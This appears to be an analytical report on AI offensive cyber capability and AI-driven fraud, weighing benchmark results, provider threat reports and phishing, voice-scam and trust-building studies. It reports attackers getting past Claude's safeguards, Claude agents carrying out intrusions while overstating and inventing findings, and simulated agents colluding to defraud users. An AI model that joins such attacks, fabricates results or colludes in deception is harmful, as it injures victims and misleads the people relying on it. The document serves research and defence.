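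AISI could no longer say how long the two models' horizons were, because its longest task takes 12 hours. It also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. There are only six long tasks, and easier or harder ones might have given a different curve. Still, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI calculates from METR's software engineering tests that the horizon there has doubled about every 4.2 months. The horizon was clearly doubling every few months by early 2026. It is uncertain whether the models that followed belong to a new, faster trend, and AISI declined to say that they do.

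### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it first offered the model only to selected organisations, to give them time to secure their software. Sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating the danger. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and separated two skills that the debate had treated as one. For exploit development, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement about the two models to early comparisons, some of which used the weaker of two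 versions of Mythos Preview. On many of the benchmarks, both models also scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws on public record across 21 organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May, just after Mythos Preview appeared. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said it found no new classes of flaw. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Other AI tools had reportedly searched that code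 already.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development, but that its advantage in finding flaws was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. This seems right, although the curl result could also mean that few flaws were left to find. Faster exploit development is dangerous even when defenders find every flaw first, because system owners take time to install patches. WannaCry, for example, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

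Anthropic's next model in the family, Claude Mythos 5, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. It completed 36.7 per cent of runs on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. Users with some skill can also remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Defenders therefore have until open-weight models catch up with closed ones to prepare for the same abilities being available without the same safeguards.

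AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate depends heavily on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 narrow tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that call for ten years of security experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it. CAISI independently reached the same conclusion. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

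Open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that a full run on the range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run and might therefore accept a low success rate.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July. CAISI and AISI tested it together and found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the range once in ten attempts. By average steps, it was about level with Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. It was much further behind in exploit development, where it never achieved arbitrary code execution on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

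AISI cautions that none of this predicts how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. When progress is speeding up, a lag measured in months can also be misleading, because an open-weight model that stays five months behind falls further behind in ability.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a top level of cyber ability, which the company calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

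- With no human help, it can discover zero-days of every degree of severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when it has only a high-level goal to work from.

A hardened system is one whose owners have configured it to resist attack. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below Critical. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. It released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

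Astra first got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Because the flaws in that benchmark were public, Astra might have seen them in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, on the website noze, puts Astra's score at 39 per cent. If that is right, familiarity with the older flaws may have contributed to the perfect score. But during the new test Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have memorised. In separate assessments led by human experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both.

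Irregular, an outside company, tested Astra on real software and devices with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones, and it solved none in the top tier, Elite. The higher rate on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that predicted difficulty is only a rough guide to difficulty for a model. Astra's discoveries included a zero-day in a widely used database program that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. On CyScenarioBench, Astra averaged 59 per cent, well above the figure for Mythos 5 three months earlier.

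Irregular also found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's classification, because both of the conditions for it involve hardened targets. Part of the explanation may be that the two companies define "hardened" differently. A current browser is hardened in the ordinary sense but may not be "fully hardened". OpenAI does not state which condition Astra met, but its summary closely follows the wording of the first. The public evidence for the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" is rather thin, consisting of one browser, one operating system and Irregular's findings. The classification is defensible as a precaution. Support for the second condition came three months later.

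### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, and its designers did not plant a route through it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated computer for administrators, and automated protection software. AISI gave each agent a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems, and the agent's only goal was to gain administrative control of the research section.

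GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the goal in all 12 of its runs. The older GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is at least 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so luck is a much less plausible explanation here than for the results on The Last Ones.

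GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even a petty criminal could afford runs at these prices.

Besides applying known techniques, the agents formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. An agent that works out a new way into a hardened network from a single stated goal comes very close to meeting OpenAI's second condition for the Critical level, although that condition concerns targets in general and Zero Energy is one simulated network.

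AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on the range so far and expects to test other developers' models later, so the results do not yet show how the newest models from Anthropic or Google compare. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations that they must reassess their resilience now.

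### Defenders, alarms and a head start

None of AISI's published ranges has had a human or AI security team that could notice an intruder and respond, though Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines. Researchers elsewhere have added defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) first ran AI attackers against passive networks, where they succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time. It then set AI agents to defend two of the networks. On a simulated military intelligence network, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 stopped the attackers from taking any of the 15 machines. On a company network, it tripled the time the attackers needed and cut the number of machines they took by 45 per cent.

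These results are good evidence that an active defence can make an attack by agents less effective. But they date from April 2026, and the strongest model in the study, Opus 4.6, never completed The Last Ones. It is still unknown how well a defended network would resist GPT-6.2 Astra. A stronger model could also defend the network, if the victim has one running before the attack begins.

Agents on AISI's earlier ranges faced no penalty for setting off alarms, which real intruders have to avoid. Agents do seem to be weak at stealth. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a public set of ranges with defences on the machines, found that agents left warning signals, missed less obvious ways in, and varied greatly between runs. Irregular saw little recent progress in stealth. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on the evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, although Astra scored 100 per cent on attacking simulated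 networks and on exploiting flaws. But an alarm stops an attack only if someone acts on it in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy was short enough to fit between midnight and the start of office hours, when many smaller organisations have nobody on watch.

The agents also had help at the start. In The Last Ones they begin inside the network, which skips a stage that often defeats attackers. This matters less than it might seem, because criminals can buy stolen passwords, and Astra's database zero-day shows that a model can sometimes find an entrance itself. Zero Energy was meant to make agents break in from outside, but a configuration error let them reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, so the error did not by itself make the task easy. Because of the error, though, nobody has measured how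 often the Astra models would succeed from the intended starting point.

Zero Energy differed from most company networks in other ways. AISI switched off one important Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and used no cloud services, on which most organisations now rely. It also had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines, both of which attackers often use to get in. Some of these differences made the range easier to attack than a real network and others made it harder, and AISI's results don't show which effect was larger.

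Saturated tests mostly understate ability, because a model's score can't rise once it solves every task. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens on narrow tasks and its simple agent software also hold scores down, and the institute expects that better software, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve the Zero Energy results. A test can overstate ability when its answers are in the training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. The best remedy is a test with new targets and tasks that models can't yet solve. Irregular's collection of real systems has both, and in September Astra still hadn't solved most of its challenges.

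AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results measure what the models can do. A customer who tried the same attack with the public version would face refusals and monitoring. Someone could avoid the company's monitoring if they stole the model's weights or used an open-weight model of equal ability, if one is released.

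## Attack campaigns that people ran with AI agents

In real attacks, unlike in tests, criminals and spies have to get past the AI provider's safeguards as well as the victim's defences. Their campaigns show what agents can do under these harder conditions, though mostly with models less capable than Astra. Much of the public record comes from Anthropic's reports on how people have misused Claude, and outsiders have found parts of it difficult to check.

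### Extortion of 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money for keeping it secret. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The agent took part in every stage of the attack. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords inside the victims' networks, wrote malicious software and copied out medical, financial and personal records. It analysed the stolen financial data to decide how much to demand from each victim, and wrote each one a tailored ransom note. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* predicts that agents will make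 this kind of tailored extortion cheap, and this campaign is an early example.

The criminal supplied the purpose and a file of standing instructions on preferred methods. Within those limits, according to Anthropic, the agent made both strategic and tactical decisions, including how to enter a network and which data to take. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to the security site OODA Loop. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" and had directed these operations. The two statements give quite different impressions of how autonomous the agent was, but they are compatible if Klein was describing execution and the later statement was describing direction.

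Anthropic does not report whether any victim paid. If all 17 had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than one per cent of the $1 billion threshold in California's and New York's laws. Stolen medical records can cause harm beyond the ransom, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any hospital or emergency service had to stop working.

The company also does not explain how it discovered the campaign. It banned the accounts and then began developing a classifier, a program that flags suspicious use, for this type of activity, so its existing classifiers were presumably not well suited to catching it.

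### Espionage against about 30 organisations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November. The company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

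The attackers built software that divided the work among several copies of Claude. A person entered a target, and the agents mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses and tested whether they could exploit them. A person then read the findings and decided whether to proceed with the break-in. Once inside, the agents collected passwords and moved from system to system, while people reviewed the passwords and authorised access to the most sensitive systems. Finally, a person approved which data to take.

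Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At their peak, requests arrived several times a second, far faster than anyone could type them. The percentage depends on what counts as work. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, the agents spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the longer reviews went with the longer runs, the operator accounted for only about 3 to 5 per cent of the time in these two steps. But in those minutes the operator decided to break in, and the rest of the intrusion depended on that decision.

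The agents also made mistakes that a competent human hacker would be unlikely to make. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group had got around Claude's safeguards, but its sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations and the authorities. There is evidence that the attackers had handed their access to some networks to other teams, so the bans may not have ended every intrusion.

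### Doubts about the espionage report

Many security researchers were sceptical. Reports on intrusions usually list indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none and named no victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the omission and argued that existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools the attackers had used.

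Other critics doubted that the campaign was new or that Claude had performed so well. Hackers have automated parts of their work for decades, often with free tools, and this campaign failed against most of its targets. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could.

Anthropic also had a conflict of interest, because it was describing its own product. A report that Claude did the work of a team of hackers is partly an advertisement for Claude, and Anthropic ended the report by urging security teams to use AI for defence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-weight models out of existence. Another reason for doubt was that Anthropic had to correct its announcement,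 which had at first put the speed of the attack at thousands of requests per second.

Anthropic has a conflict of interest, but that doesn't explain the whole report. The company admitted that attackers had got past its safeguards and that its model made things up, neither of which helps its sales. The criticism about missing evidence is stronger. Without indicators or named victims, outsiders had to take the company's word for the 80 to 90 per cent figure, the attribution to China and the number of breaches.

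The security company Irregular accepted Anthropic's account. Its article *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* calls the campaign a step change because earlier attackers had used models as helpers, while this group used one as its main operator. But Irregular works with AI developers, and the article interprets Anthropic's findings without adding independent evidence.

Other providers reported less dramatic activity at the time. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. In November Google's threat analysts described malicious software that used a language model to write commands during an attack. They said it was the first such software they had seen in a live operation and attributed it to a Russian military intelligence group targeting Ukraine. The model supplied one part of the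 attack and did not run the campaign.

### Campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are the main intrusion campaigns:

| Operator | Targets | Agents' part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Ran deceptive email campaigns, maintained malicious software, extracted and sorted data | Mail from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
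| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Software suppliers, an airline, an energy company and others | Nearly all the work in one breach of a software supplier | More than a terabyte of data from one technology provider; data belonging to thousands of a software supplier's customers |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock, surveyed foreign government networks | Student data from an education company; citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
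| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Surveyed targets and tested ways in, in parallel | About 26 gigabytes from one victim; no access to the unreleased Claude model that the attacker wanted |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, including European political parties and media | Surveyed targets, reviewed code, checked findings | Internal access to at least 14; about 140,000 records that included political opinions |

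The hacktivist's campaign is perhaps the best evidence of how much one person can now do. Working alone, the hacktivist broke into a third of the targets and built a search engine for looking up members of a political movement by name. It combined the stolen material with tens of millions of rows of data, much of it from older breaches. Anthropic believes campaigns on this scale would previously have required teams of operators.

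The agents were also fast. The ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft within hours at one software company. At another victim, they used one stolen access token, which works in place of a password, to take full control of the cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian group's agents revised its malware whenever a security product detected it. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise an attacker's tools, but automatic revision removes much of that time.

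People remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. The Russian operators made each targeting decision themselves but otherwise stepped in mainly to refine their agents' instructions. The ShinyHunters affiliates set broad goals and often did not understand the networks their agents were in. The Chinese-speaking group left its search for flaws running while its members were away, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

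Anthropic warns that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step. Agents let attackers reach more victims at lower cost, but the harm from each breach still depends on who the victim is and what the attackers take. Lower costs could also make smaller victims worth attacking.

Anthropic also writes that none of these operations depended on an entirely novel technique, although the Chinese-speaking group found previously unknown flaws in a major security product and the hacktivist used an undocumented flaw to enter at least four websites. The kinds of attack were probably familiar even though some of the flaws were new. A defender who knows a kind of attack well can still lose to it if nobody has repaired the flaw it uses.

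Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel it had seen, so they do not represent ordinary misuse. A broader study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common activity was using AI to write malware or similar attack tools, which 67.3 per cent of the accounts did, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). A person who asks a model for a tool and then uses it is carrying out an advised attack. Some of the 832 surely went beyond this to delegate attacks, but delegated campaigns are probably a small part of the misuse.

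The later evidence answers some of the criticism from 2025. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the operations, which other organisations can check against their own records. In July, Microsoft had independently described part of the Russian campaign, which targeted hotel guests' devices. The results on AISI's cyber ranges also make it more plausible that agents could do most of the work in a real intrusion. But none of this confirms the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the 2025 campaign. Microsoft's findings support the claim that the Russian intrusions happened, but they do not establish Claude's share of the work.

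### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean operation called TraderTraitor, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denied it. The theft was far larger than anything in Anthropic's reports, but there is much less public evidence that AI agents contributed to it.

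*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's own incident report. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they posed as an employer and approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They put him through several rounds of interviews and sent him a coding test that contained malicious software. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start withdrawing cryptocurrency, and emptied the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

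People disagree about how much AI mattered. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) treats this as blaming AI for the theft, although the quoted sentence is about hacking in general. Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) reports that security experts told Bloomberg the hackers may have used models to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. The experts cite the growing precision of recent attacks. Although the article's title presents the use of AI as fact, Constantin notes that nobody has confirmed it.

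Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attackers used classic methods for every step except the one that involved Binance's own AI tool, and that "none of it required a model". He sees the attack as new because Binance had AI that the attackers could turn against it.

Segal's argument shows only that the hackers could have done nearly all of this without AI. But a claim that AI made the theft possible needs evidence of something AI did, and the only publicly documented example is the internal tool. Binance has not explained how much that tool contributed. The theft's precision is poor evidence of AI's role, because skilled human hackers can also be precise, and the FBI had already linked the same group to a $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Until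 more evidence appears, the Binance theft is best counted as a human operation with one known step that involved AI.

The theft is also a real example of an attack that caused an enormous financial loss but much less disruption. The day after it, Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had suspended deposits and withdrawals and would cover all losses. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total. Binance had also replaced 98 per cent of the affected assets from its own funds, according to AFP's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026). Even excluding the frozen money, the loss is well above the statutory threshold, but the public evidence does not establish that a model materially contributed to it.

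### How large the campaigns were and what providers miss

In the campaigns where agents clearly did most of the work, the attackers reached dozens of organisations and stole records about very large numbers of people. None of these campaigns is known to have disrupted a country or a sector, partly because the attackers wanted secrets or money and had little to gain from shutting anything down. The lack of disruption is therefore weak evidence about what the same agents could do for someone who wanted to cause it.

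The attacks on software suppliers came closest to society-scale harm. The ShinyHunters affiliates broke into one supplier and through it reached thousands of its customers. NotPetya and the faulty CrowdStrike update spread in a similar way. The affiliates stole data and left the customers' systems running, but the same kind of access can sometimes allow sabotage. At the energy company, they claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as their claim, and criminals have reasons to exaggerate.

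The models used in these campaigns were also noticeably less capable than the best ones. Attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic says safeguards on those models greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The public record contains no confirmed criminal campaign that used a model as capable as those that took over AISI's Zero Energy network.

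Providers can report only the attacks they detect, and it is difficult to know how many they miss. The extortionist and the Chinese group both attacked several organisations before Anthropic stopped them. More careful attackers, who make fewer requests or attack fewer victims, may never appear in a report. The published cases could be more sophisticated than ordinary misuse but clumsier than the best attackers' work.

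A provider also sees only what people do with its own models. Irregular points out that attackers can spread a campaign across several providers, so that each sees only a fragment that looks reasonable by itself. Attackers can also use stolen accounts. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers, who also paid for it.

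Binance knows what it lost and how the thieves got in, but it can't tell from its own records whether the thieves used a model to choose the engineers or write the fake recruiter's messages. If they used a model through a provider's service, the provider may have records. If they ran an open-weight model on their own computers, investigators would probably have to seize those computers to find out.

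## Fraud carried out by AI agents

Unlike an intruder, who has to defeat software, a fraudster has to win a person's trust. Most individual losses are small, so a very large fraud usually needs many victims, and until recently someone had to spend hours on each one. If agents can do this work for a few cents, labour no longer limits the volume of fraud, though other factors may.

Romance scams show how much labour fraud can take. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust through weeks of text messages. The other 13 per cent included managers, technicians, money launderers and the senior staff who talked victims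 into fake cryptocurrency investments.

### Personalised phishing emails

In phishing, a fraudster poses as a trustworthy sender to get someone to click a link, open a file or give up a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient, which used to require a person to research each target.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that looked up each target online, wrote a personalised email and sent it (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Twelve per cent of recipients clicked on an ordinary phishing email, compared with 54 per cent for emails by human experts, 54 per cent for the tool's emails, and 56 per cent when a person could correct the tool's work. The team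 needed about 34 minutes per target to do the research and write the email by hand, while the tool did both for about four cents per target.

These results are two years old and less conclusive than the matching percentages suggest. Each group had about 25 people, so a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate from 35 to 71 per cent. The human experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, so the study did not compare the tool with an expert who had researched each target.

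In a much larger test, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 employees of a German university, TU Braunschweig. Some emails were generic and some were personalised by open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware. About 10 per cent of recipients clicked in the personalised emails, compared with about 4 per cent for the generic ones. A security researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets achieved a click rate of 24.2 per cent, but needed almost 12 hours for the whole batch. The automated system took about 45 seconds per email and cost less than three cents for each.

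Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but part of that difference comes from who received which email. The system could personalise emails only for staff with information about them online, whereas most of the generic emails went to staff without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had an online presence, which allows a fairer comparison.

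| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, written by AI | Generic, written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

People with an online presence clicked on the AI-personalised email about 1.5 times as often as on the generic AI email and about twice as often as on the human one. Personalisation made little difference for people with the most information online. Each generic email went to only about 100 people in each of the first three rows, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

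A click also isn't a loss. Leaving aside the operator's own time, Heiding and colleagues' economic model of phishing comes down to

profit per email = m × p × q − c,

where m is the money from a successful fraud, p is the chance of a click, q is the chance that a click leads to a payment, and c is the cost of the email. They set m at $136 and c at 5 cents. With their tool's click rate and a q of 2.35 per cent, an email brings in about $1.72. At the 10 per cent click rate from Braunschweig, it would still bring in about 32 cents, six times its cost.

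The weak point is q, because the researchers found no credible estimate for fraud and instead used the rate at which legitimate businesses turn clicks into sales. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. If a person did that work at the average American wage, four hours per victim would use up the entire $136.

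Students and university staff aren't typical fraud victims, so Heiding and Lermen tested older people in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025). They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11 per cent) clicked a link. The click rate per email was 4.5 per cent, close to the rate for the generic emails in Braunschweig. The paper describes the 12 people as "compromised", though they had only opened a web page.

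### Telephone scams

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested a voice agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could use a web browser while talking to a victim. The agent attempted five kinds of scam, five times each, and completed 9 of the 25 attempts (36 per cent). It managed a bank transfer only once in five attempts, taking 26 actions on a real bank's website during a call of about three minutes. In the other scams, many failures came from mishearing the victim.

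A researcher played a credulous victim in these calls. The experiment therefore showed that an agent could operate websites while holding a conversation, but did not test whether it could persuade anyone.

Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, tested only persuasion. They gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a call and asked those who got a scam whether they would comply. Across five scams, 16.5 per cent said they would or might comply. The highest rate was 36 per cent, for a call in which an AI imitated the voice of a relative in distress. Participants had no money at stake, and they might respond differently to a real call. Fear could make them more likely to comply, but they could also hang up if they became suspicious.

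*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices, mentions controlled experiments with an earlier system called ViKing, in which automated callers extracted sensitive information at substantial rates.

Telephone fraud by AI agents was close to break-even with the models tested in the voice study. The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, estimates that a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI voice models would earn their operator between $1 and $3 an hour. At that rate, the system would have to make calls day and night for 226 to 655 days to recover its development cost of about $16,000.

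However, American wages are a poor comparison for much of the fraud industry. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model, and that cost was the main barrier to automation. Models of a given ability have quickly been getting cheaper to run, so this barrier may not last.

### A week of messages

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could build the kind of trust that romance scams depend on. Twenty-two volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days. They thought both were human, but one was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The conversations were platonic, and on the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46 per cent) installed the app for the agent and four (18 per cent) did so for the human. The volunteers also trusted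 the agent more, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

Wired's headline, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026), overstates this evidence. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. According to the study, real scammers have months of practice and much stronger reasons to succeed. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may account for some of the difference. The study had only 22 volunteers, mostly from one university community, so the result is a poor guide to how much better an agent would be than a professional scammer.

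The study is much better evidence that an agent can pass as a human friend for a week. Some volunteers became suspicious, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was a person after all. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but it also suggests that a warning at the right time could help people spot an AI.

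### Groups of agents on a simulated platform

One operator could also run a group of agents that vouch for one another. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network in which 100 agents played ordinary users and ten others had instructions to defraud them. The fraudsters could post publicly, send private messages and ask for money. With the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, they defrauded 41 per cent of the users. When the researchers stopped them from sharing information and coordinating, the figure fell to 17 per cent.

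All the victims were language models, and some models are far easier to deceive than others, so the 41 per cent figure is not a forecast for people. In another test, ten fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 deceived 11 per cent of users when a fairly small model played the users, and 1 per cent when DeepSeek-V3 played them. The effect of coordination is more informative, because nothing else changed between the two runs that measured it, though it might also be different with human victims.

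A larger network did not reliably give the fraudsters more victims. Ten fraudsters deceived about 12 users out of 100, 15 out of 200 and 7 out of 500. This is probably because Ren and colleagues limited the fraudsters to the activity level of ordinary users to make them harder to spot. The simulation therefore leaves out much of what makes automation attractive to real criminals, who could run more agents or make each one more active, though they would risk detection. In the simulation, a monitoring agent that banned suspicious accounts reduced the share of defrauded users from 15 to 3 per cent without banning any innocent users.

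### Consent and ethics

Researchers can't take people's savings to test a scam, so all the experiments on people stop before any money is lost. They measure clicks, stated intentions or the installation of a harmless app, and the share of people who would go on to pay is unknown. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) stopped even earlier and asked participants how suspicious its emails looked, because testing them on the people they targeted raised "substantial ethical concerns".

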